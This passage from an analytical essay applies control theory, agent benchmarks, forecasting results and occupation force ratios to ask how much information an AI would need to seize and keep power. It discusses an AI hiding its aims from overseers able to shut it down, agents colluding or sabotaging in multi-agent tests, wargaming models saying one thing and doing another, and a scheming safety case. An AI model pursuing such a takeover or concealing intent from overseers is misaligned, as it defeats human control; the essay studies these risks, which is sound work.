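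A planner can also put too much weight on accuracy. *The Forecast Trap* (2022) describes how a manager can get mediocre results from a model that forecasts well when a less accurate model would have led to better decisions. An AI wouldn't necessarily need the most accurate model of a society available, only one that reliably distinguished actions that would advance its goals from those that wouldn't.

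### How much information correction requires

Control theory, the mathematics of keeping systems on course, gives minimum requirements for correction. One is the law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s and which concerns the number of available responses. Its simplest form applies to a regulator that faces *D* kinds of disturbance and has *R* possible responses, where no response gives the same result for two different disturbances. Such a regulator can't reduce the number of different outcomes below *D*/*R*. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, there will be at least 4 outcomes. To get the same outcome every time, the regulator needs 12 responses.

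Under Ashby's limit, an AI that knew exactly what was wrong with a power grid but could only switch one generator on or off would fail to keep the grid running. But the limit is lower when a single response works against many disturbances. A well-insulated house needs less heating control because the insulation reduces the effect of small changes in the weather. Galbraith's slack works the same way.

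The data-rate theorem sets another limit, on how fast information has to arrive. If a controller knows a quantity's distance from its target to within an interval 8 miles wide, and errors double every day, the interval will be 16 miles wide the next day. With one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question, the controller can learn which half of the interval contains the true distance, and the interval is 8 miles wide again. With less than one bit a day, the uncertainty would keep growing. New disturbances also add to it, so the controller needs slightly more than one bit a day.

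Real systems have many variables that affect one another. For a linear system, in which effects are proportional to their causes, engineers can usually find combinations of the variables that each grow or shrink by a fixed factor at every step. These factors are the system's eigenvalues, written *λ*. They can be complex numbers when the system oscillates, so the theorem uses their magnitudes. A combination is unstable if its magnitude is above 1. The controller can keep the system within bounds only if it receives information at a rate

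*R* > log₂|*λ*₁| + log₂|*λ*₂| + …

where the sum covers only the unstable eigenvalues. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) credits the general version to Tatikonda and Mitter, and stresses that the stable combinations need almost no information. A planner can mostly ignore whatever settles down by itself.

If the errors in a thousand independent quantities each double daily, the controller needs about a thousand bits a day. That is 125 bytes, roughly the length of a short sentence. If the errors doubled every hour, it would need 24,000 bits a day, which is still less than two pages of plain text. Correcting the pinball's path takes log₂5, or about 2.3, bits per bounce, which comes to 28 bits over 12 bounces. A player who plans all 12 bounces before launching needs the same 28 bits at the start. In this case, correction therefore spreads the same total amount of information over time,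 so that no single measurement has to be impossibly precise.

The theorem only guarantees that the error stays limited, and the limit may be too large for the purpose. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple controller that receives one piece of information each day, which side of the target the quantity is on. If errors grow by a factor of *a* each day and each day adds a new shock of at most *B*, the error eventually stays within *B*/(1 − *a*/2). With *M* possible messages instead of two, the same reasoning gives *B*/(1 − *a*/*M*). The table uses shocks of up to 1 mile a day.

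| Daily growth in the error | Possible messages each day | Largest lasting error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2 | 4 miles |
| 1.9 times | 2 | 20 miles |
| 1.9 times | 4 | 1.9 miles |
| 2 times | 2 | No limit |
| 2 times | 3 | 3 miles |

Allowing four possible messages instead of two adds one bit a day and cuts the lasting error from 20 miles to 1.9. A little more information can greatly help a controller that has barely enough.

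Kostina and colleagues also deal with rare, very large shocks. Their improved controller regularly uses a message to check whether the quantity is still in the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops its usual corrections and searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the quantity. Russia's 2022 plan for Kyiv apparently had no equivalent check.

### What one observed bit can buy

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a related limit that isn't confined to linear systems. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, and a coin that is certain to show heads has none. As Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, put it formally:

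entropy reduction with observation ≤ best reduction without observation + information observed

Each bit that a controller observes can therefore remove at most one extra bit of disorder. Their example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, with a controller that can only flip it or leave it alone. Without observing the switch, the controller can't reduce the disorder, because the switch is still equally likely to be at 0 or 1 after a flip. If the controller observes one bit, the switch's position, it can flip the switch only when it is at 1, so that it always ends at 0.

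The first term on the right matters more for low-information strategies. If the controller also had a reset button that put the switch at 0 from either position, it wouldn't need to check the switch's position. A locked door keeps everyone out of a room without anyone tracking who wants to enter. Curfews and border closures work in a similar way, although they need people to enforce them and most of the public to obey. An AI that could take strong, general-purpose actions would need much less information than one that had to deal with each person separately.

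Touchette and Lloyd's limit covers a single round of observing and acting. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) notes that the version for many rounds is very weak, because each action can also use measurements from earlier rounds. The limit therefore can't be used to estimate how many bits of information a long campaign would take.

### Knowing how things work

Correcting an error also requires knowing which actions will reduce it. A government that responds to growing protests with more police will calm them in some circumstances and enlarge them in others. If it misjudges which effect more police will have, responding faster will make the protests grow faster, because each correction increases the error.

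Researchers have tried to prove how much an agent must understand in this sense. The best-known older result, Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, establishes only that some optimal regulator has a fixed response to each state of the system, and that response could be trivial. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that this is much weaker than what the theorem supposedly shows, which is that any good controller of a system must contain a model of it.

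Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind proved something closer to the popular version. They consider an agent making decisions in an environment where many things might change. The agent's regret is how far it falls short of the best possible policy. If regret stays low across a large enough set of changes, then in almost all cases someone could work out an approximate causal model from the agent's decisions. This model is a map of what affects what and how strongly. It gets more accurate as regret falls, and is exact for an optimal agent.

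One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received an unfamiliar treatment. The treatment cures some diseases and causes side effects, but the doctor can't experiment on the patients to find out which. To keep making good decisions, the doctor must already know how the treatment affects each disease and how the diseases produce symptoms. Memorising which symptoms usually went with which diagnosis on the old ward wouldn't be enough.

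The theorem covers only decisions that don't change the environment, such as making a diagnosis, so it doesn't apply to attempts to take power. Richens and Everitt expect that others can remove this restriction. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), covers agents that pursue goals over several steps, including steering the environment into a desired state, but only if they can see the whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the environment and face random events.

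A causal model doesn't have to be a live picture of the world, so these results support the sceptics less than they may seem to. The doctor's knowledge of how a treatment works could be years old and still be useful, while a patient's temperature reading may be out of date within an hour. In the earlier model of data age, causal knowledge changes slowly, so an AI could acquire much of it before starting a takeover. How much it needs depends on how many kinds of change it has to cope with. A thermostat needs almost no causal knowledge because it has one job in a narrow range of conditions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about designing models, which need to capture only the properties relevant to their purpose.

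### Why a thousand bits a day isn't the whole cost

The data-rate theorem covers only the information that reaches the controller, and it assumes that conditions are otherwise very favourable. Its tiny numbers therefore don't show that steering a country takes less information than a short email contains.

The theorem assumes that the controller knows how the system behaves. If a system is 8 to 10 miles from its target and that distance exactly doubles each day, it will be 16 to 20 miles away the next day, a range of 4 miles. If the controller knows only that the distance grows by a factor of 1.8 to 2.2, the range is 14.4 to 22 miles, nearly twice as wide. Nobody knows even that precisely how fast a rumour will spread through an officers' mess. The theorem also doesn't carry over neatly to nonlinear systems. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information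 Constraints* (2019) explains that keeping such a system near a chosen point and bringing it under control from anywhere are fundamentally different problems. An AI might therefore learn to keep a ministry running on ordinary days and still be unable to restore order after a coup.

The classical theorem also assumes that the state is measured perfectly and specifies only how much of that measurement has to reach the controller, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* They prove that the same minimum applies to sensing itself, so even a perfect controller will fail if its sensors supply too little information about the unstable parts of the system. Information above that minimum may still not be enough if the remaining uncertainty is awkwardly distributed, for instance split between two very different possibilities.

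The strike on the school at Minab shows how much work a single bit of information can take. Whether the building was a school or a military site was a yes-or-no question, and the US military already had the answer. But someone had to know which question to ask, find the answer among a vast amount of other data and get it into the right database. Other bits, such as whether a general who confides in nobody is loyal, may not be in any data at all.

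Delay also makes errors larger. Suppose errors double daily and each day brings a shock of up to 1 mile. A controller that acts on information *D* days old has not yet countered the last *D* shocks. The latest contributes at most 1 mile, the one before it at most 2 miles, and so on, for a total of at most 2^*D* − 1 miles. The maximum error is 1 mile with a delay of one day, 31 miles with five days, and 1,023 miles with ten. More intelligence can't remove these errors if nobody could have foreseen the shocks. An AI could think much faster than a human staff, but it would still have to wait for trucks to arrive and for people to carry out its instructions.

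An opponent can make correction harmful by falsifying the feedback it relies on. Suppose a quantity is 10 miles below its target, its distance from the target doubles every day, and a controller then moves it 10 miles in whichever direction the daily report indicates. After a true report, the controller pushes up and the quantity stays 10 miles below the target (−20 + 10 = −10). After one false report, the controller pushes down and the quantity ends up at −30. Even if every later report is true, the quantity goes to −50 and then −90, because a 10-mile correction is now too small. The range check in Kostina and colleagues' design would catch this, unless the opponent falsified the check as well. Iraq's decoy launchers exploited American feedback in much the same way, since aircrews kept reporting successes that hadn't happened.

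Even accidental transmission errors leave a risk of large control errors. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that over many kinds of unreliable channel, the probability of a large error falls, at best, as an inverse power of its size. If the probability fell with the square of the size, an error ten times as large would be only a hundred times rarer. A factory that can stop and restart might tolerate this, but an AI that people would shut down after its first serious mistake could not, even if its average error was small.

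The people overseeing an AI also use feedback, and they might need even less information than it does. Someone with the authority and ability to switch it off needs only to know reliably whether it is trying to seize power. The AI would have a strong reason to hide this, just as officers hide their loyalties from a coup plotter. In a takeover attempt, both sides would therefore be adjusting their actions to counter each other, and how much information each needed would depend on how well the other hid it.

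### Steering totals and controlling individuals

Much of government consists of managing aggregates such as inflation. A central bank influences inflation by changing an interest rate, without knowing what each household will buy. Engineers can similarly reduce the drag from turbulence, which is chaotic, without predicting the path of each eddy. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) describes controls at a wall that do this by opposing the motion of the fluid passing over it.

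Totals are often easier to predict than individual behaviour because individual differences cancel out. If each of a million workers independently has a 10 per cent chance of joining a strike, the expected number of strikers is 100,000 and the standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 300. A planner could predict the total to within less than 1 per cent without knowing who would strike. To make sure that particular people stayed at work, the planner would need information about each of them and a way to influence them. If each person's behaviour drifted like the doubling error, the data-rate theorem implies that the planner would need only a million bits a day for all the workers, but would have to watch a million people to collect them.

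This cancelling out fails when people influence one another. If news of an arrest would give every worker the same chance of striking, either 5 or 15 per cent, the number of strikers would be around 50,000 or 150,000, and having more workers wouldn't narrow the gap. Heninger and Johnson make the same distinction for chaotic systems. Many have predictable statistics, but some can settle into entirely different patterns depending on how they start, and the statistics of others change unpredictably. Coups resemble the systems that depend on how they start, since a small shift in officers' expectations can decide which side nearly all of them back.

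The difficulty of prediction also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. *The Physics of Climate Variability and Climate Change* (2019) recalls John von Neumann's observation that short-term weather forecasts are the easiest, long-term climate forecasts are the next easiest, and forecasts for the period in between are the hardest. Social forecasting may also be hardest in the middle range. *FuturICT* (2011), a plan for large-scale modelling of society, expects useful long-term forecasts for only a few global trends, such as population growth, and says the exact timing of events will usually be hard to predict. It relies on short-term anticipation and adjustment for most purposes, and warns that publishing a prediction can make it fail. An AI might keep its predictions secret, but its actions could still reveal them.

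Several tasks in a takeover depend on what individuals do rather than on totals. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing a plot and reporting it. The expected number of reports is one, and the chance of none is 37 per cent (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). An AI that steered public opinion very well on average could still fail because of one official it hadn't thought to watch.

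## Whether today's AI systems can keep track of a changing world

A planner can adjust its plan to a change only if it notices the change. The AI systems most able to carry out long plans today are language-model agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run programs, search files and send messages. The model gets most of its knowledge from training, which ends months before anyone uses it. An agent's ability to follow a coup or a military campaign therefore depends partly on where it can store what it learns after training.

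### Three places to keep a new fact

One place a model holds knowledge is its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge is always available, but it is old. By the earlier formula for data age, if training ended six months ago, a fact that lasts a year on average has a 61 per cent chance of still being true, and one that lasts ten days has almost no chance. Weights are therefore better suited to knowledge of how ministries work than to the position of a ship.

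A model can also take in new information through its context window, the text it can use while it works. A new report can be added immediately, word for word, but space is limited. Several commercial models accept about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. If each of the 179 data sources behind CENTCOM's version of Maven produced 1,000 tokens of text an hour, they would fill a million-token window in under six hours. Models also tend to use details less reliably when those details are deep inside a very long text.

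The agent can also write to outside memory, such as a file of notes or a database. This memory has practically no size limit, but a record there can't affect the agent's decisions until the agent looks it up. The American analyst who noticed the changes to the school at Minab recorded them in a tool that had no connection to the target database. An agent with access to both could still have missed the changes if it had searched only the target database.

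| Place | How a new fact gets in | Main cost | What tends to go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training | Computation, and testing the changed model | Older knowledge, and the fact's source and date |
| Context window | A person or program adds it to the text | More computation at every later step | Details in long texts, and everything that someone removes to make room |
| Outside memory | The agent writes a record | Searching, and correcting old records | Whatever the agent doesn't think to look up |

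### Learning without forgetting

Continual learning would let a model keep improving its weights from experience after its initial training. The main obstacle is that training on new facts damages old knowledge. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta measured this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They taught a small model new facts and then retested it on unrelated questions. Its score fell by 89 per cent after ordinary training, by 71 per cent after training only a small add-on, and by 11 per cent after their own method, which changes only the few parts of a memory layer that the new facts use most.

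That is a large improvement, but a system that tracks the world would have to update itself repeatedly. If each daily update erased 1 per cent of the remaining older knowledge, about 37 per cent would be left after 100 days (0.99¹⁰⁰), unless the developers retrained the system on what it had lost.

Getting a fact into the weights in a usable form is also hard. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), researchers at MIT trained a model on short passages and then asked it questions about them with the passages removed. The model answered 33.5 per cent correctly, hardly more than before training. After it learned to write its own study notes and trained on those, it answered 47 per cent. A model would normally do much better with the passage in its context window.

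In late 2026, Anthropic's engineers chose outside memory to keep a large group of agents up to date with one another. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes agents that shared their notes, tasks and finished work through a database. A takeover by an AI that never updates its weights is still possible, since a human staff also relies heavily on files. But the AI would have to relearn from its notes, each time, anything that experienced officers know without looking it up. Notes work better for facts than for skills, because skills such as telling when a general is lying are hard to write down.

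### Long tasks with checkable answers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of what agents can do. For most of its tasks, it pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

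The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can keep working. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that when agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. It also treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many copies of an agent could share the work, and it treats a search through 10 million words the same way. Much of the work of tracking the world can be divided like this. Checking whether 1,000 supply dumps have moved consists of many short tasks, so a model with a one-hour horizon might do it nearly as well as one with a 27-hour horizon. A long horizon matters more for working out what the movements mean, since each conclusion depends on earlier ones.

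Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the exact figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so lengthening the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

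The kind of task matters more here than either problem. METR designed its main set of tasks to be self-contained, well specified and scorable by a program. The person or agent gets the necessary facts at the start, and nobody is trying to falsify them. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

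METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On evaluation design, however, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

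Work inside AI companies is also messier than a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, failed 75 per cent of the complex coding tasks for running models, and succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs. Of these jobs, checking training runs is the closest to tracking something that changes, but it is a favourable case because the state of a run is recorded in numbers that are not designed to mislead.

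Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80 per cent success rate, time horizons based on METR's chart are 33 times those OpenAI reports internally and 41 times Google's. The ratios are rough because the METR figures are extrapolated from other test scores. A planner would need at least 80 per cent reliability, since a plan with five independent steps succeeds 33 per cent of the time if each step has an 80 per cent chance of success, but only 3 per cent of the time if each has a 50 per cent chance.

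### Forecasting world events

Forecasting tournaments come closer to testing whether AI can track the world, because the questions concern real events and nobody knows the answers in advance. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means they did equally well.

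| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to show that the professionals were really better (*p* = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Pooling more bots gave worse results, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. An AI that combined many of its own estimates would face the same problem if it couldn't tell which were good.

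Other comparisons give similar results. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents and skilled human forecasters statistically indistinguishable on its ForecastBench test in July. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete. De Neufville now works with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus results support the change of mind. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

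Evidence that AI matches the best human forecasters weakens any argument that AI can't follow world affairs. It counts less against Barak and Edelman's claim about diminishing returns, because they might expect the same result if humans were already near the limit of what can be forecast. A clear and growing AI lead over human forecasters on questions several months ahead would be stronger evidence against their claim.

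A planner also needs conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if it takes some action. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the best humans on these questions and expected it to improve gradually.

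Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner about cause and effect. For example, a government might send extra police to 80 of 100 tense towns and 20 of 100 calm ones. If the police reduce the chance of a protest from 80 to 60 per cent in a tense town and from 10 to 5 per cent in a calm one, protests would occur in 49 of the 100 towns with extra police (48 tense and 1 calm) and in 24 of the 100 without (16 tense and 8 calm). A forecaster who knew only that a town had extra police would be right to think a protest more likely there, but a planner who concluded that police cause protests would be wrong, because the police make protests less likely in both kinds of town.

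Researchers cannot rerun a country's history to check a causal forecast, so the Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations, in which they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Alexander also notes that both human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI. In the summer of 2026, forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and by November it had. An AI planning years ahead would have to predict how capable rival systems would become, and forecasters have predicted AI progress poorly.

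The tournaments leave out some of the hardest parts of keeping track of the world. Somebody else writes the questions, so the forecaster never has to work out that a particular building is worth asking about. The answers must become public before anyone can score the forecasts, which rules out most questions about secret loyalties. The forecasts also don't usually affect the events they predict.

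### Shops, games and simulated crises

Vending-Bench, a test that Andon Labs introduced in 2025, has an agent run a simulated vending machine for months and deal with the results of its own decisions. The agent starts with $500, pays a small daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with about $2,200 on average, while a person who tried it reached $844. But the model's worst run ended with less than $500. Agents failed by forgetting orders or by assuming that goods had arrived because the delivery date had come. These failures didn't coincide with the context window filling up, so a larger context window alone wouldn't have fixed them.

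In a harder version that runs for a simulated year, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Later models have probably narrowed the gap, but the world in this test is small, with one machine and a few suppliers.

Real customers were harder to handle. In spring 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office for about a month. The model lost money, sold some goods below cost and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Late that year, reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* tested a newer version of the shopkeeper in their newsroom. They persuaded it to give stock away, and one of them used forged board documents to undermine the AI manager meant to supervise it. The agent received the new information promptly and acted on it, but didn't recognize that it was false.

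Poker and Diplomacy test how well an AI system copes with opponents who hide their cards or intentions. The program Pluribus beat professional players at six-player poker in 2019. In 2022 Meta's Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, where seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at once. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. But each program had trained on a single game with fixed rules, and Cicero could always see where every army was.

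General-purpose agents are less successful at dealing with one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments in which groups of Claude agents failed to coordinate, and sometimes colluded or committed sabotage. Agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, making clear requests and getting clear answers. They have trouble when nobody is in charge and they must treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals. A political seizure of power consists largely of dealing with people who are peers in this sense.

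In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 wargames against each other, each simulating a nuclear crisis between states. Before each move, a model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It could then announce one action and take another. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive in games with a known deadline.

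Payne's study is good evidence that language models can reason about deception and reputation. It is weaker evidence that they understand real leaders, because their opponents were other models and some of their predictions may have been right only because the models think alike. The models also received a neat account of each turn. In a real crisis, producing that account would be most of the work, and the account could be wrong.

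### A thousand agents with one database

Armies delegate partly so that central command needs to know less, but team members still have to know what the others have done. Anthropic's experiments in mathematics show how quickly team members can lose track of each other's work and how much a shared record helps.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents, directed by a researcher, wrote 13 million lines of code in 11 days. According to Martin, the first attempts broke down because the agents lost track of the project's progress and couldn't work together well. A platform with a shared graph solved this by linking every statement to the smaller statements it depended on, so that any agent could look up which pieces were ready to work on.

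In November Anthropic replaced the platform with ordinary tools and replaced the researcher's direction with a lead agent in charge of 999 helpers. The agents received 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the approach and 47 results from the earlier proof. They used a database to claim tasks and leave notes, and submitted finished proofs to a shared code repository, where a program graded them. The team finished in 28.7 hours, which amounts to up to 28,700 agent-hours, or more than three years of continuous work by a single agent. Its proof was one-seventh as long as the original.

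A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, so they could hardly have kept up by messaging one another. A shared database lets each agent read what it needs, as the table in Fighter Command's operations room did for the people around it. When about 100 agents shared one computer, more than half of the runs exhausted its memory, storage or processing power, so in November the engineers gave every agent its own virtual machine.

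The experiment therefore tested whether many agents can maintain a shared picture of a large project. It is strong evidence that they can, under two conditions that wouldn't hold in a takeover. First, a proved theorem stays proved, so old entries in the store never went out of date. Second, a program could check every proof, so one agent's mistakes couldn't easily spoil the others' work. In a takeover, a report that a general has changed sides may be false when it arrives or out of date by evening, and no program can check it.

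### Guesses that look like facts

Without a checker, a shared database can contain any errors the agents enter, and some models are much more likely than others to guess when they lack a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and counts how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The other rates in the table are from the firm's October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The last column is for a hypothetical system that has to fill in 1,000 facts and can supply 800 of them correctly.

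| Model | Guesses when it doesn't know | False entries among the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 118 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 22 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 8 |

The false entries do more harm than the gaps, because another agent reading the database can see that a field is empty but not that an entry is wrong. If a plan relied on 10 of the facts picked at random, the chance that all 10 were free of guesses would be about 28 per cent with the first model and 92 per cent with the last. But the last model would leave 192 blanks, and a planner who needed those facts would have to find them.

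These rates don't measure a model's total errors, because a model that knows more has fewer occasions to guess. The test also measures recall, and an agent that can search should guess less, though the false report of a nuclear cargo on a Chinese ship suggests that access to real intelligence doesn't remove the problem. Developers can evidently reduce guessing a great deal, so guessing is a weak reason to expect that AI systems in general will remain unable to keep an accurate picture of the world.

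### How much awareness severe harm requires

Developers have tried to define how much awareness a model would need to do serious damage. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The safety case addressed scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge about itself. DeepMind then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and argued that the model lacked these abilities.

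Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found that the two sources cited to show that situational awareness is needed didn't establish "basic" awareness as the right minimum. At most, those sources and the others DeepMind cited show that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. The reviewers thought the test results moderately supported the claim that the model didn't reliably display the specific behaviours tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack basic awareness in actual use.

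The reviewers also looked for cases of severe harm without exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. In both cases, the harm came from access to a privileged system and the failure of ordinary checks. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's update cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone.

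Neither company needed any information about the outside world to do this damage, which supports the view that some kinds of harm require very little of it. But taking power is harder than breaking things. CrowdStrike's update gave nobody control over the airlines and hospitals it disrupted, and people had good reason to repair their computers quickly. The review removes one proposed minimum for severe harm without supplying another, and neither document includes an estimate of how much a system would have to know about the wider world to seize and keep power.

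### The combination nobody has tested in public

Forecasting bots follow real events but don't act on them. Agents in Vending-Bench act for months, but in a tiny world. Payne's models faced opponents who lied, but were told the state of the war. Maven labels real sensor data, but people review its labels, and it was wrong about 40 per cent of the time according to the Pentagon's 2024 figures. No public test combines these demands, so none measures whether an agent can keep a broad picture of the world accurate for weeks while facts go out of date, opponents plant false information and its own actions change what it observes.

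Such a test would be possible in a simulation. The organisers could give an agent several thousand facts about an invented country, change some of them every hour without announcing it, and let a human team forge a few of the reports. Each day, they could compare the agent's beliefs with the truth and record how old its errors were. They could vary the number of sources it had to find out how quickly its decisions got worse as it lost sources.

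An agent that does well on each part may not do well on the whole. Suppose an agent notices 90 per cent of important changes, rejects 90 per cent of forgeries and correctly predicts the effect of its response 70 per cent of the time. If these successes are independent, it will correctly handle a change that comes with one forged report about 57 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7). One error could also lead to another, because an agent that accepts a forgery will use it to judge the next report. But a capable agent might catch at one stage what it missed at another, as the controller with a range check did.

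## What holding power requires after it has been seized

An AI takeover has to last much longer than the seven days for which plotters must hold power before Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful. A coup may depend on a few facts, most of which stop mattering once it is over. Afterwards the ruler has to keep finding out who is organising resistance, whether farms and factories are still producing, and whether its own agents still obey.

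Over a long rule, even small gaps in this knowledge become dangerous, because a ruler can't rely on luck every month, even if luck got it through the night of the takeover. A ruler with a 1 per cent chance each month of missing a plot that would overthrow it has a 30 per cent chance of lasting ten years (0.99¹²⁰). To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, it would need a monthly risk below about 0.009 per cent. These figures assume a constant monthly risk, but real risks change, and a ruler who survives the first few years is often safer afterwards.

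### The size of an occupation

Research on occupations gives a rough idea of how much work holding power takes. *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan, 1995) calculates the ratio of soldiers and police to inhabitants in past operations. Quinlivan, a RAND analyst, thought the number of insurgents mattered much less, because most of the force has to protect and control ordinary people where they live. The last column of the table applies each ratio to a country of 50 million people.

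| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants | Force for 50 million people |
|---|---|---|
| American zone of Germany, after the surrender | 2.2 | 110,000 |
| UN operation in Cambodia, early 1990s | 2.2 | 110,000 |
| Ordinary policing in the United States | 2.3 | 115,000 |
| Punjab, India, early 1990s | 5.7 | 285,000 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 330,000 |
| Malaya in 1952, and Northern Ireland | About 20 | 1,000,000 |

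The highest ratio, which became a well-known rule of thumb, would mean 160 million soldiers and police for the world's 8 billion people. Human forces also need rest and retraining. If a third of the units are deployed at any time, on six-month tours, each unit gets only a year between tours, and keeping a million people on duty takes three million. Machines would need repairs but not leave.

The evidence for the rule of 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants is weak. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) describes Quinlivan as concluding that success required this ratio, and reports that a 2003 update implied Iraq would need 500,000 foreign troops. But in his 1995 article, Quinlivan calls his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and treats large forces as necessary for success, not sufficient. US doctrine adopted the figure in 2006 and had dropped it by 2014, according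 to Small Wars Journal. The foreword to McGrath's *Troop Density*, a US Army history, says the figure rests on "some questionable assumptions".

Later estimates of the force needed vary widely. The Dupuy Institute's follow-up, *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II*, reports that Army analysts who examined 42 insurgencies put the minimum at 2.8 per 1,000 people, with more needed as violence rises. Another statistical analysis estimated a 50 per cent chance of success with 16 per 1,000 and a 75 per cent chance with 40. For a population of 50 million, these figures range from 140,000 to 2 million.

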